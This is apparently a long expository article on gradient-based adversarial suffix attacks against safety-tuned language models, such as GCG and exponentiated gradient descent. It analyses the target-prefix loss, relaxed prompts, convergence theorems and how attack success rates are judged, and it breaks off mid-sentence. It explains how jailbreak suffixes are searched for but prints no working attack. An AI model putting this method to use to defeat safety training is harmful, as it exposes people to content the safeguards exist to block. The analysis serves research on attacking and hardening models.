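# Convergence guarantees and attack success in gradient-based adversarial prompt search

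## The attack as an optimisation problem

An adversarial prompt is an input that makes a language model do something its developers trained it not to do. People wrote the early ones by hand, but researchers now also use programs to search for them. Such a program treats part of the prompt as unknown and changes it step by step, using gradients, which measure how the model's output would shift if the input shifted slightly. A few of these methods come with a convergence proof, which shows that the search settles at a point of a certain kind. Whether the proof also guarantees that the attack works depends on what the search minimises, which prompts it searches over, and how researchers later measure success.

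### Tokens, refusals and suffixes

A language model handles text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can read and write, usually tens of thousands. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program generates an answer by using these probabilities to choose a token, adding it to the sequence and running the model again. The probability of a stretch of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the tokens before it.

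Models learn from vast amounts of internet text, some of it objectionable, and can reproduce what they learned. Developers therefore train them further, and a model that has had this training is called safety-tuned. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards more constructive refusals, the most common approach has been to teach the model to refuse unsafe requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which reports on OpenAI's GPT-5, describes a newer approach that penalises unsafe content according to its severity and otherwise rewards helpfulness. A model trained this way may give a partial answer with nothing dangerous in it, so a response that isn't a refusal isn't necessarily harmful.

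*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave the attack its standard form. The attacker takes a request that the model would refuse and appends a fixed number of extra tokens, called the suffix. The search can change only the suffix. The request, the model's weights and the hidden instructions that a chat service wraps around the user's text all stay the same. Computing gradients requires access to the weights, so in practice the attacker needs a model they can run on their own machine.

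### The target loss

A search needs a number to push down. Zou and colleagues took it from the way a compliant answer begins. They fixed a short opening, of the type "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and looked for suffixes that make this opening likely. Call the opening the target prefix and its tokens $y_1, \dots, y_H$, and let $x$ stand for the whole prompt, suffix included. The target loss is

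$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Each term is zero if the model is certain to produce that token and grows without limit as the token's probability approaches zero. If the prefix has ten tokens, each with probability 0.9 given the earlier ones, the whole prefix has a probability of about 0.35 and the loss is about 1.05. A loss near zero means the model will almost certainly begin its answer with the target prefix.

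The attacker does not actually want an opening. The attacker wants a harmful answer, and someone or something has to decide which answers are harmful: a rule, a trained classifier or a human reader, all of which go by the name of judge. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write this real goal next to the usual one. If $Y$ is the set of all responses to the request that the judge would call harmful, the quantity to minimise is

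$$-\log \sum_{y \in Y} p(y \mid x).$$

Nobody can compute that sum, because $Y$ contains combinatorially many texts, but one can estimate it by sampling answers from the model and sending them to a judge. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, built an attack on such an estimate, using up to four answers at each step. Repeatedly generating whole answers takes a lot of compute. The target loss takes much less, because the prefix is known in advance and one pass through the model gives the probabilities of all its tokens. The result also has a gradient with respect to the input.

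Why an opening, and not a complete harmful text? Zou and colleagues objected that a complete text singles out one answer where many would do, and perhaps one that the model would hardly ever write. Their bet was that a model which has begun to comply will probably carry on complying. That makes the target loss a surrogate loss, one that the search minimises because it cannot get at the real goal directly. Elementary probability shows where the bet sits:

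$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{prefix})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{prefix}) + P(\text{no prefix})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no prefix}).$$

The target loss, $-\log P(\text{prefix})$, does not measure the chance of harm once the model has produced the prefix. Zou and colleagues noted that a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would make "Sure" a likely first word, which is one reason their target prefix repeats the request. More generally, Geisler and colleagues call the objective inconsistent because improving it need not improve the attack, and add that even an "all-powerful" optimiser might produce an attack that fails.

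### The size of the search, and the relaxed prompt

Zou and colleagues gave every method in their comparison 20 tokens to optimise. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^{20}$ possible suffixes, or about $1.3 \times 10^{90}$. For Falcon, an open model with a vocabulary of about 65,000, there are about $10^{96}$. Their own search ran for 500 steps and tried 512 candidates at each, so it computed the exact loss of about 256,000 suffixes per run. Exhaustive search is infeasible, and there is no way to certify from a run of this kind that the best suffix has been found.

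Gradients raise a further difficulty, because they describe small changes and tokens do not change by small amounts. There is nothing halfway between "cat" and "seven". The usual remedy is to enlarge the set of prompts until there is something halfway, and Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, set it out clearly. Write a suffix of $L$ tokens as a matrix $X$ with one row per position and one column per vocabulary entry. In each row, put a 1 in the column of the token at that position and 0 everywhere else. This is the one-hot matrix, and it is merely another notation for the same suffix. Now allow any number between 0 and 1 in each cell, on condition that every row still sums to 1:

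$$X \in [0,1]^{L \times V}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{V} X_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ for every position } i.$$

Each row has become a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and the whole matrix is a relaxed prompt.

The model can process such an object. It first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, which amounts to multiplying the token's one-hot row by a table of embeddings. A row with 0.6 in one column and 0.4 in another yields a weighted average of two embeddings. No user could type this mixture, but the target loss and its gradient are well defined at that point.

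The simplex is the set of all distributions over the vocabulary. With three tokens it is a triangle. Its corners, or vertices, are the distributions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, which give one token all the probability, and every blend lies on an edge or inside. With 32,000 tokens the simplex has 32,000 vertices, and a relaxed suffix of 20 positions consists of one point from each of 20 such simplices, or 640,000 numbers in all. The relaxed loss is the target loss at a relaxed prompt, and the discrete loss is the target loss at a prompt made of actual tokens. Since every actual suffix is also a relaxed suffix, with a vertex at each position, the lowest relaxed loss cannot exceed the lowest discrete loss. It may well be lower, in which case no string of text attains the minimum of the loss being optimised.

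### Two ways to search

Relaxed descent moves through the simplices in small steps that lower the relaxed loss, then converts the result into tokens, usually by taking the most probable token in each row. Gradient-guided token search works with actual tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to estimate which swaps are worth trying.

The older idea, token search, appears in *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacks classifiers that read text character by character, such as one that sorts news stories by topic. *HotFlip* uses gradients to estimate the effect of each possible character replacement, which avoids running the classifier once per replacement. If $J$ is the classifier's loss, replacing character $a$ with character $b$ changes it by roughly $\partial J/\partial x_b - \partial J/\partial x_a$, where $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the two characters' cells in the one-hot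 matrix. A single forward and backward pass is therefore enough to rank all the replacements. In one of the paper's examples, changing one letter moved a story about Soweto from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same estimate to study what language models already knew, rather than to attack them. It searched for "trigger" tokens that would draw out this knowledge. Because the estimate is only first-order, *AutoPrompt* used it to make a shortlist, then computed the true probabilities for those candidates. With the resulting triggers, the language model RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91% accuracy and no further training. Zou and colleagues then applied the procedure to safety-tuned chat models, minimising the target loss and considering candidate swaps from every position of the suffix at once.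 Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), became the baseline for later attacks.

Relaxed descent did badly at first. In the 2023 comparison, a relaxed method called GBDA got no harmful answers from Llama 2, Meta's open chat model, when it optimised a suffix for each request separately, while GCG succeeded on 56% of requests. A year later, Geisler and colleagues reported that projected gradient descent, with some control over how blended the rows may become, matched GCG on the Vicuna model with a fraction of the computation. After a minute per prompt, its success rate was 87%, against 83% for GCG. Those figures come from checking the answers for set phrases. When Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, rebuilt projected gradient descent and tested it on a later Vicuna with a stricter check, it succeeded on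 29.5% of requests. Their own method, exponentiated gradient descent, came with a convergence theorem and reached 31.5%.

### What an attack success rate is

All these percentages are attack success rates. Take $N$ requests, run the attack on each, let the model answer, and give each answer to the judge, which returns 1 for harmful and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate (ASR) is the mean of the $N$ verdicts:

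$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \text{judge}(\text{request}_k, \text{answer}_k).$$

The result depends on several choices not shown in the formula: the requests, how the program picks tokens when the model answers, the budget (the number of steps, model calls or seconds the search may use) and, above all, the judge.

Reported success rates for GCG on Llama 2 vary widely, partly because studies judge success differently. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt at the requested behaviour, with human judgement where needed, and reported 56%. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) lists 54% after a filter for refusal words, a check by ChatGPT and a manual review. Biswas and colleagues required two automated judges to agree and found 13.5%. Zhu and colleagues labelled answers by hand, accepted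 only those that were complete, on topic and realistic, and found that about one attack in ten succeeded. The requests and budgets differed too, so the judge does not explain the whole spread. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the judge and the budget.

### Five claims between a proof and a success rate

A paper may prove that its search converges and also report that its attack succeeds. A reader has to accept five separate claims to infer the attack's success from the proof.

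1. The theorem covers the algorithm that the experimenters ran.
2. The point to which the algorithm converges has a low relaxed loss.
3. The loss stays low after rounding, when actual tokens replace the blends.
4. A prompt of actual tokens with a low discrete loss makes the model give a harmful answer.
5. The stopping rule returns such a prompt if the search has found one, and the judge classifies the answer correctly.

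Any one of them can be false while the other four are true. Coverage is the easiest to check, and it can fail without harming the attack. Biswas and colleagues state that their theorem does not extend to the variant of their method that uses Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each step using past gradients. Their experiments use Adam, so the guarantee does not apply to them, but the attack still worked on some requests.

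A convergence theorem that covers the search guarantees only that it converges to a stationary point, where no permitted direction lowers the loss to first order. The loss there can still be too high for the attack to succeed. Rounding can also make the attack fail. A relaxed prompt may have a low loss only because it blends two tokens, neither of which achieves that loss alone. The rounding gap, which is the discrete loss after rounding minus the relaxed loss before it, is then large. Geisler and colleagues observed in 2024 that effective discrete prompts seemed much harder to find than relaxed ones.

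Even a suffix of real tokens with a low loss may fail to produce a harmful answer. Geisler and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which GCG found a suffix that gave the target prefix a probability above 60% on Google's Gemma 1.1, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly.

The last claim depends on how successes are counted, and the count can be wrong in either direction. A judge may label a harmless answer harmful, or the budget may run out just before the search finds a suffix that works. The claim also fits poorly with the theorem, which concerns where the search path ends. Biswas and colleagues round the relaxed prompt at every step, as they did in their earlier conference paper, *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025). After a fixed number of steps, they return the suffix with the lowest discrete loss seen so far, which can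 come from anywhere along the path.

Their results show how much convergence of the loss and attack success can differ. The median loss over 50 requests falls close to zero within the first 200 passes on each of four sets of requests, though the plot's caption doesn't name the model. The success rates, over 200 requests per model, range from 20.5% on Llama 2 to 60% on Mistral. These results aren't enough to determine why about four in five requests failed on Llama 2. The search may have stalled, rounding may have spoiled a good relaxed prompt, or the model may have begun with the target prefix and then written something harmless.

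## What convergence to a stationary point means in a non-convex problem

A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. A convex loss has only one valley, so a search that cannot find a way down has reached the minimum. The target loss is a non-convex function of the relaxed prompt, so it may have many valleys of different depths, with ridges and passes between them.

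Mathematicians use the word "convergence" for four different statements about a search on such a loss:

1. The loss values settle towards some number.
2. The gradient tends to zero.
3. The iterates, which are the successive points that the search visits, approach one point.
4. That point is a global minimum, so no other point has a lower loss.

On a smooth loss with a suitable step size, the first two can be proved in a few lines of algebra. The third needs an extra condition on the loss, which most losses in practice satisfy. Only the fourth would let an attacker know how low the loss ends up, and it does not follow from the other three.

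### The standard rate

Suppose that the loss $F$ has an $L$-Lipschitz gradient, meaning that between any two points the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance between them. The constant $L$ limits how sharply the loss can curve, so the loss at a new point $y$ cannot exceed a certain parabola drawn from the old point $x$:

$$F(y) \le F(x) + \nabla F(x)\cdot(y-x) + \frac{L}{2}\|y-x\|^2.$$

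Gradient descent with step size $1/L$ moves from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1} = x_t - \frac{1}{L}\nabla F(x_t)$. Putting that move into the inequality gives

$$F(x_{t+1}) \le F(x_t) - \frac{1}{2L}\|\nabla F(x_t)\|^2.$$

Every step therefore lowers the loss, unless the gradient is already zero. Since the target loss never increases and can't go below zero, its values must converge to a limit, which proves the first statement.

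Now add up the inequalities for $T$ steps. The intermediate losses cancel, and what remains is

$$\frac{1}{2L}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla F(x_t)\|^2 \le F_0 - F_T \le F_0 - F^*,$$

where $F_0$ is the starting loss, $F_T$ the loss after $T$ steps and $F^*$ the lowest value the loss can take. However long the search runs, the squared gradients never add up to more than $2L(F_0 - F^*)$, so they must tend to zero. That proves the second statement. The smallest of $T$ numbers can't exceed their average, which gives the standard rate:

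$$\min_{0 \le t < T}\|\nabla F(x_t)\|^2 \le \frac{2L(F_0 - F^*)}{T}.$$

If $L = 100$ and the starting loss is 2 above the minimum, the right-hand side of the bound is $400/T$. To guarantee a gradient of length at most 0.01, this must fall to $0.01^2 = 0.0001$, which takes 4,000,000 steps. With the 500 steps that Zou and colleagues used in their own search, the bound guarantees only a gradient of length at most about 0.89.

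Four million is a worst-case figure. The bound applies to every loss with those values of $L$ and $F_0 - F^*$, and many of these losses need far fewer steps. For example, $50x^2$ has the same values when started at $x = 0.2$, with $L = 100$ and a starting point 2 above the minimum, but a single step of size $1/L$ reaches the minimum exactly.

Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2021), in *The exact worst-case convergence rate of the gradient method*, improved the bound to $4L(F_0-F^*)/(3T+2)$, which reduces the four million steps to about 2.67 million. They also showed that the worst case exists by constructing a function of one variable that attains the new bound. Its slope is the same at every point the search visits, so descent keeps going downhill without reaching flatter ground.

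A better algorithm wouldn't help much on this class of losses. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* that for any method, even one that uses randomness and higher derivatives, some loss requires a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the gradient tolerance. Improving on this requires stronger assumptions about the loss. In the companion paper, *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II*, the lower bound for deterministic gradient methods falls to $1/\epsilon^{12/7}$ if the second derivatives are also Lipschitz, and on convex losses a known method needs about $\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$ steps. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, the three expressions are 10,000, about 2,700 and about 460.

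All of this assumes that $L$ exists and that whoever sets the step size knows it. Patel and Berahas (2024), in *Gradient Descent in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients*, point out that losses from data science often have no single $L$ that holds everywhere. Relaxed prompts lie in a bounded region, where a loss with continuous second derivatives does have an $L$, but it may be so large that the steps must be tiny.

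### A valley that is not the lowest

The algebra above never compares one valley with another. Consider

$$f(x) = x^4 - 2x^2 + 0.5x.$$

Its slope is $4x^3 - 4x + 0.5$, which equals 0.5 at $x = 1$. Descent from there moves left, and with a step size of 0.01 the first step goes to 0.995. The slope shrinks toward zero as the search converges to a point near $x = 0.93$, where the value is about −0.52. The losses fall, the gradient vanishes and the search has a single limit, so the first three statements are all true. But the global minimum is near $x = -1.06$, where the value is about −1.51.

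To reach the lower valley, the search would have to cross a hump near $x = 0.13$, where the value is about 0.03, but descent with small steps never goes uphill. If these values were target losses, the difference of 1.0 between the two valleys would make the target prefix about 2.7 times less likely at the point where the search stopped.

Plotting a one-variable loss shows its lowest valley, but searching everywhere becomes impossible with many variables. Carmon and colleagues cite a classical result of Nemirovski and Yudin that, for a loss with a Lipschitz gradient in $d$ dimensions, the worst-case number of evaluations needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the global minimum grows at least like $(1/\epsilon)^d$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $d = 20$ that is already $10^{20}$, and a relaxed suffix of 20 tokens has 640,000 coordinates. A dimension-free bound like the standard rate can therefore exist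 for stationary points but not for global minima.

### Stationary points on the simplex

So far the search could move in any direction. In a relaxed prompt, the weights in each row must stay non-negative and sum to 1, so the search can change a row only by moving weight from some tokens to others. This constraint changes what counts as a stationary point.

Let $p_j$ be the weight on token $j$ in one row, and $g_j$ the partial derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Moving a small amount $\delta$ from token $a$ to token $b$ changes the loss by about $\delta(g_b - g_a)$. If both tokens have positive weight, the move is possible in either direction, so neither direction lowers the loss only if $g_a = g_b$. If $b$ has no weight, weight can only flow into it, and that fails to help as long as $g_b \ge g_a$. A row is stationary, then, when there is some number $c$ such that

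$$g_j = c \ \text{ if } p_j > 0, \qquad g_j \ge c \ \text{ if } p_j = 0.$$

Tokens with positive weight share the same partial derivative, and no other token has a smaller one. A relaxed prompt is stationary when every row satisfies this condition, each with its own $c$. The condition is a special case of the first-order conditions that Chen and So (2026) give for any set of linear constraints in *On the Iterate Convergence of Bregman Projected Gradient Method*.

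Suppose a row puts weights 0.6, 0.4 and 0 on three tokens, and the partial derivatives of the loss are 2, 2 and 5. The row is stationary on the simplex because, to first order, shifting weight between the first two tokens leaves the loss unchanged and moving weight to the third raises it. However, the gradient is $(2, 2, 5)$, which is far from zero. In their theorem on exponentiated gradient descent, Biswas and colleagues describe the limit as "a point of zero gradient". This condition is stricter than stationarity on the simplex, and even the best prompt there may not meet it.

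A proof of the second kind of convergence on the simplex therefore has to use a quantity other than the length of the gradient. One candidate is how far the search moves at each step. Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary gradient step and then returns to the nearest allowed point. Chen and So recount that, on a non-convex loss with a convex set of allowed points, the shortest move so far shrinks to zero at a known rate. With this method, a move of length zero means the point is stationary.

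With exponentiated gradient descent, small moves are weaker evidence that the search is near a stationary point. This method multiplies each token's weight by a factor that depends on its partial derivative, then rescales the row so that it sums to 1. A weight near zero therefore changes very little in each step, even when increasing it would lower the loss. *Spurious Stationarity and Hardness Results for Bregman Proximal-Type Algorithms* (Chen, Li and So, 2026) illustrates this with two tokens and the loss $-p_1$. The best row is $(1, 0)$. At $(0, 1)$ the partial derivatives are −1 and 0, so moving weight to the first token would lower the loss, and the row is not stationary. Each step multiplies the ratio $p_1/p_2$ by $e^{\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a starting ratio of $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion, the two weights become equal only after 200 steps.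 After 150 steps the row has hardly moved, and the first token still has less than 1% of the weight.

Chen and colleagues prove that this can happen at every vertex that isn't stationary. For any number of steps, there is a starting point from which the search stays close to that vertex throughout. The vertices are the actual tokens, so a row that has come very close to a bad token may stay there for an entire realistic budget. Starting with evenly spread weights avoids the problem at first, but on a non-convex loss the search may move into such a corner later. In one of their examples, a related method with a different formula for the weights searched a square. It started far from the wrong corner and still spent more than 5,000 steps near it, while projected gradient descent reached the global minimum from the same start in fewer than 50. Prompt search uses neither that formula nor a square,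 so the example shows only that the trap is possible without a contrived start.

### Approaching a single point

The iterates can fail to approach a single point even when the loss settles and the gradient vanishes. In 1944, Haskell Curry described a surface that is lowest on a circle and has a gully spiralling in towards it. Mahony, Absil and Andrews (2004), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, give a formula for such a surface, which they call the Mexican hat. Descent with infinitely small steps starts inside the circle and follows the path $\theta = 1/(1-r^2)$, where $r$ is the distance from the centre and $\theta$ is the angle in radians. The path has gone round about 8 times at $r = 0.99$ and about 80 times at $r = 0.999$, and it keeps circling without end as $r$ approaches 1.

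The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, named after the mathematicians Krzysztof Kurdyka and Stanisław Łojasiewicz, rules this out. Optimisation papers often shorten it to "KL", but it is unrelated to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has the same abbreviation and measures how much two probability distributions differ. A reader of attack papers may well meet both. For example, Biswas and colleagues add a Kullback–Leibler term to their loss to push the relaxed prompt towards actual tokens.

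Łojasiewicz's original inequality concerns a stationary point $x^*$. It requires constants $c > 0$ and $\mu$ between 0 and 1 such that, near $x^*$,

$$\|\nabla F(x)\| \ge c\,|F(x) - F(x^*)|^{\mu}.$$

This inequality means that the loss must still have some slope while it is some way above its final value. For $F(x) = x^2$, the slope is $2|x| = 2F^{1/2}$, so $c = 2$ and $\mu = 1/2$. For the flatter $x^4$, the slope is $4F^{3/4}$. Kurdyka's generalisation replaces the power with other increasing functions, and later work extended it to losses with kinks.

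The inequality puts a limit on how far the search can still travel. For descent with infinitely small steps, a short calculation shows that the rest of the path is no longer than

$$\frac{(F(x) - F(x^*))^{1-\mu}}{c\,(1-\mu)}.$$

For $x^2$ this is $|x|$, the exact distance to the minimum. A path of finite length can't circle forever, so it must converge to a single point. The argument for discrete steps is similar. Boţ, Csetnek and László (2014), in *An inertial forward-backward algorithm*, give it for a method with momentum. They first show that the loss values converge, then that any point to which the iterates keep returning is stationary. They need the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property only in the last step, to prove that the whole sequence has a single limit.

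This requirement is mild. Łojasiewicz proved his inequality for every analytic function, meaning one that can be written as a power series near each point. A loss built entirely from exponentials, products and other analytic operations is analytic. Mahony and colleagues write that counterexamples are "few and far between" in practice.

Convergence to a single stationary point took longer to prove for methods like exponentiated gradient descent, because the usual arguments measure distance in a way that breaks down at the edge of the simplex. Convergence also depends on the choice of distance. *Curiosities and counterexamples in smooth convex optimization* (2020) gives a smooth convex problem on which a method of this family, with a specially built distance, never converges to a single point. Chen and So's paper of August 2026 adapts the property to the entropy-based distance behind exponentiated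 gradient descent and uses it to prove convergence to a single stationary point for a broad class of losses, including analytic ones, provided that the step size suits the loss. This result concerns only the limit, so it doesn't rule out the long stalls near a vertex.

This matters little to whether an attack works. A search that kept circling among equally good prompts would suit an attacker as well as one that stopped at one of them. Analyticity also doesn't affect which valley the search ends in. The polynomial $x^4 - 2x^2 + 0.5x$ is analytic, but descent from $x = 1$ still ends near 0.93, the higher of its two local minima.

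### Saddle points and restarts

Some stationary points are saddle points rather than local minima. A saddle point is a minimum along some directions and a maximum along others, like the top of a mountain pass. The function $x^2 - y^2$ has one at $(0, 0)$. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 multiplies $x$ by 0.8 and $y$ by 1.2 at each step. The search converges to the saddle point if $y$ starts at exactly zero, but if $y$ starts at one millionth, the search eventually moves away, and $y$ passes 1 after 76 steps.

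Saddles are generally unstable in this way. Absil and Kurdyka (2006), in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems*, proved that on an analytic loss, descent with infinitely small steps stays close to a stationary point after a slight push if and only if that point is a local minimum, the lowest point in its neighbourhood. For steps of finite size, optimisation researchers have proved that small random nudges near a suspected saddle are enough to move a gradient method away from it, and that such a method ends up close to a local minimum. The proof assumes that every saddle has at least one direction in which the loss curves strictly downwards and that the search is unconstrained. It therefore doesn't automatically apply to the simplex, where a search may come to rest against an edge.

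In some problems, a search only needs to escape saddle points. Carmon and colleagues mention examples, such as certain forms of matrix completion (filling in the missing entries of a table), in which every local minimum is a global minimum or close to one. For those problems, a convergence theorem comes close to guaranteeing success. The argument would apply here only if the target loss were proven to have the same property. The polynomial shows why we can't assume it does, since the point near 0.93 is a local minimum and small nudges won't carry a search over the hump.

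Restarting from a different point might reach the lower valley. On that polynomial, descent with small steps finds it from any start to the left of the hump. About 53% of starts drawn uniformly between −2 and 2 fall there, so the chance that ten independent starts all miss the lower valley is about 1 in 2,000. In general, if each run succeeds with probability $q$, at least one of $n$ independent runs succeeds with probability $1 - (1-q)^n$.

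But $q$ can be tiny, and nobody knows it in advance. For example, the sum of 20 copies of the polynomial, each with its own variable, has $2^{20}$ local minima, about a million, and only one of them is global. A random start leads to the global minimum only if all 20 variables begin on the correct side, which happens about 3 times in a million. A thousand restarts would therefore find it with a probability of about 0.3%. Restarts also cannot show that the lowest loss found is the lowest possible.

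The attack doesn't need the global minimum, only a loss that is low enough. In the example with 20 variables, a typical random start gets 10 or 11 of them right, and many local minima are nearly as good as the best one. How common good local minima are depends on the particular loss, so a theorem that holds for all smooth losses can't determine it.

### Why training reaches low losses anyway

The success of language model training raises the question of whether poor local minima are a serious concern in prompt search. Training is also a non-convex problem. It adjusts billions of weights by gradient steps and routinely reaches low losses, with no guarantee of finding a global minimum. Carmon and colleagues cite the success of such local searches on neural networks as one reason to study stationary points.

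The usual explanation for the success of training is over-parameterisation. A large network has so many adjustable weights, relative to what it has to fit, that very good solutions are plentiful and one usually lies within reach of a random start. By count alone, a relaxed suffix also looks over-parameterised, with 640,000 adjustable numbers to make perhaps ten target tokens likely. The model receives each row only as a blended embedding, however, so the search effectively has fewer numbers to work with. At 4,096 numbers per embedding, a common size for a model with seven billion weights, 20 positions give it about 82,000, which is still a great many for ten tokens.

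The rest of the explanation applies less well here. The theorems behind it are mostly about training the weights of very wide networks from random starting values, whereas here the weights are frozen and only part of the input changes. Safety training has also shaped those weights to make a compliant opening unlikely after a harmful request. During training, the weights can change until the network fits the data, so there is good reason to expect a minimum loss near zero. A suffix can only give the frozen model blends of its existing embeddings, and some requests may have no suffix of that length with a loss near zero. Actual tokens leave much less freedom, since 20 choices from a vocabulary of 32,000 amount to about 300 bits.

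Over-parameterisation makes it plausible, but does not prove, that relaxed descent often finds a low loss. The falling median loss that Biswas and colleagues plotted supports this, but only for the models and requests they tested. The search could still have converged to a stationary point if the loss had levelled off at 5, so convergence alone does not imply a low loss.

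## A convergence theorem for exponentiated gradient descent, and whether it applies

Biswas and colleagues proved a convergence theorem for their attack and measured how often the attack succeeded, so their paper helps show how much such a theorem can explain. The theorem concerns exponentiated gradient descent on relaxed prompts. Other results largely close a gap in its proof, but even the corrected theorem does not cover the search that produced the published success rates.

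### How the update works

Take one row of a relaxed prompt, with weight $p_j$ on token $j$, and let $g_j$ be the partial derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. One step of exponentiated gradient descent with step size $\eta$ replaces $p_j$ with

$$p_j' = \frac{p_j\,e^{-\eta g_j}}{\sum_k p_k\,e^{-\eta g_k}}.$$

The numerator multiplies each weight by a factor that is smaller for tokens with larger derivatives. The denominator rescales the row so that it sums to 1 again. Suppose three tokens have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and derivatives 2, 1 and 4. With a step size of 0.1, their new weights are about 0.502, 0.333 and 0.165. The second token gains most because it has the smallest derivative.

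Adding the same number to every derivative in a row doesn't change the update, because the rescaling cancels it. Since the update multiplies the weights, a positive weight never becomes zero, and a zero weight never changes. Projected gradient descent adds and subtracts instead, so it can reduce a token's weight to zero and later make it positive again.

Biswas and colleagues describe the rescaling as a projection onto the matrices whose rows sum to 1. The rescaled matrix is the one closest to the matrix before rescaling, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,|\,p) = \sum_j q_j \log(q_j/p_j)$ for rows that sum to 1. This measure suits long rows. *Stochastic Mirror Descent under Iterate-Dependent Markov Noise* (2026), which studies noisy versions of such methods, gives an error bound that depends on the gradient's largest entry with this divergence. With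 ordinary distance, the bound depends on the gradient's length, which can grow with the square root of the number of entries, about 179 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 in the paper assumes that the loss $F$ is differentiable, with a Lipschitz gradient, on the space of all real matrices of the right size. It states that the search then converges to a critical point of $F$, the "point of zero gradient" mentioned in the previous section, if the step sizes $\eta_t > 0$ are small enough. The step sizes may vary from step to step.

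The proof begins by rewriting the update as a small minimisation problem. If $C$ is the set of relaxed prompts, the next prompt $X_t$ is the $X$ in $C$ that minimises

$$\eta_t\,\langle \nabla F(X_{t-1}),\, X\rangle + \mathrm{KL}(X\,|\,X_{t-1}).$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Apart from a constant, this term is the first-order estimate of the loss at $X$, scaled by the step size. The other term penalizes moving far from the current prompt.

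It is easy to check that this gives the same update. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to all the new weights $q_j$ in a row must be equal, so there is a constant $\lambda$ with

$$\eta g_j + \log(q_j/p_j) + 1 = \lambda.$$

Solving for $q_j$ gives $p_j e^{-\eta g_j}$ times the constant that makes the row sum to 1. The proof is correct up to this point.

For the rest, Biswas and colleagues rely on Boţ and colleagues, who study the forward-backward algorithm. It minimises the sum of two functions, only one of which has to be smooth. It takes a gradient step on the smooth function and handles the other exactly by solving a small minimisation problem. In prompt search, the smooth function is the loss. The other is an indicator function, which is 0 at every relaxed prompt and infinite everywhere else, so the search never leaves $C$.

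Boţ and colleagues allow several measures of distance, each built from a convex function $h$ called the kernel:

$$D_h(x,y) = h(x) - h(y) - \nabla h(y)\cdot(x-y).$$

This is the Bregman distance, the height of $h$ at $x$ above its tangent at $y$. With the kernel $\frac12\|x\|^2$, it is half the squared Euclidean distance, and the algorithm becomes projected gradient descent. With the negative entropy $\sum_j x_j \log x_j$ as the kernel, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence on the simplex, and the algorithm becomes exponentiated gradient descent. Biswas and colleagues conclude that their update is a special case of this algorithm and that the existing convergence proof applies. They made the same argument earlier in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*.

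The formulas do match. However, Boţ and colleagues prove convergence only for kernels with particular properties, and negative entropy lacks one of them.

### Checking the conditions

The condition on the loss is the least problematic. Biswas and colleagues note that their theorem excludes models that use ReLU, an activation function equal to $\max(0,z)$. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the gradient of the loss need not be Lipschitz. This exclusion doesn't affect their experiments, because Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral use the activation function SiLU, and Falcon and MPT use GELU, both of which are smooth.

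Boţ and colleagues also need a kernel that curves upwards at least as much as some parabola. Negative entropy meets this condition on relaxed prompts, because the second derivative of $x\log x$ is $1/x$, which is at least 1 for every weight between 0 and 1. Without momentum, their argument then gives

$$F(X_t) \le F(X_{t-1}) - \frac{1-\eta L}{2\eta}\,\|X_t - X_{t-1}\|^2,$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient. If $\eta$ is below $1/L$, every step that moves the prompt also lowers the loss, and the moves eventually become very short. This much of the proof holds for exponentiated gradient descent.

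Biswas and colleagues fixed $\eta$ at 0.1 because that value worked best in most settings. This step size is below $1/L$ only if $L$ is below 10, and they give no estimate of $L$. The loss may still fall steadily with a step larger than $1/L$, but this inequality no longer guarantees it.

Boţ and colleagues also require the step sizes to stay above some positive number, which Theorem 1 omits. Steps of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on add up to only 0.2. With these steps, a search that starts from equal weights on a row of two tokens with the loss $-p_1$ converges to about 0.55 and 0.45, although moving more weight to the first token would still lower the loss. The experiments used a constant step size, so the omission matters only to the wording of the theorem.

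The serious problem concerns the slope of the kernel. To get from short moves to a stationary point, Boţ and colleagues consider the vector

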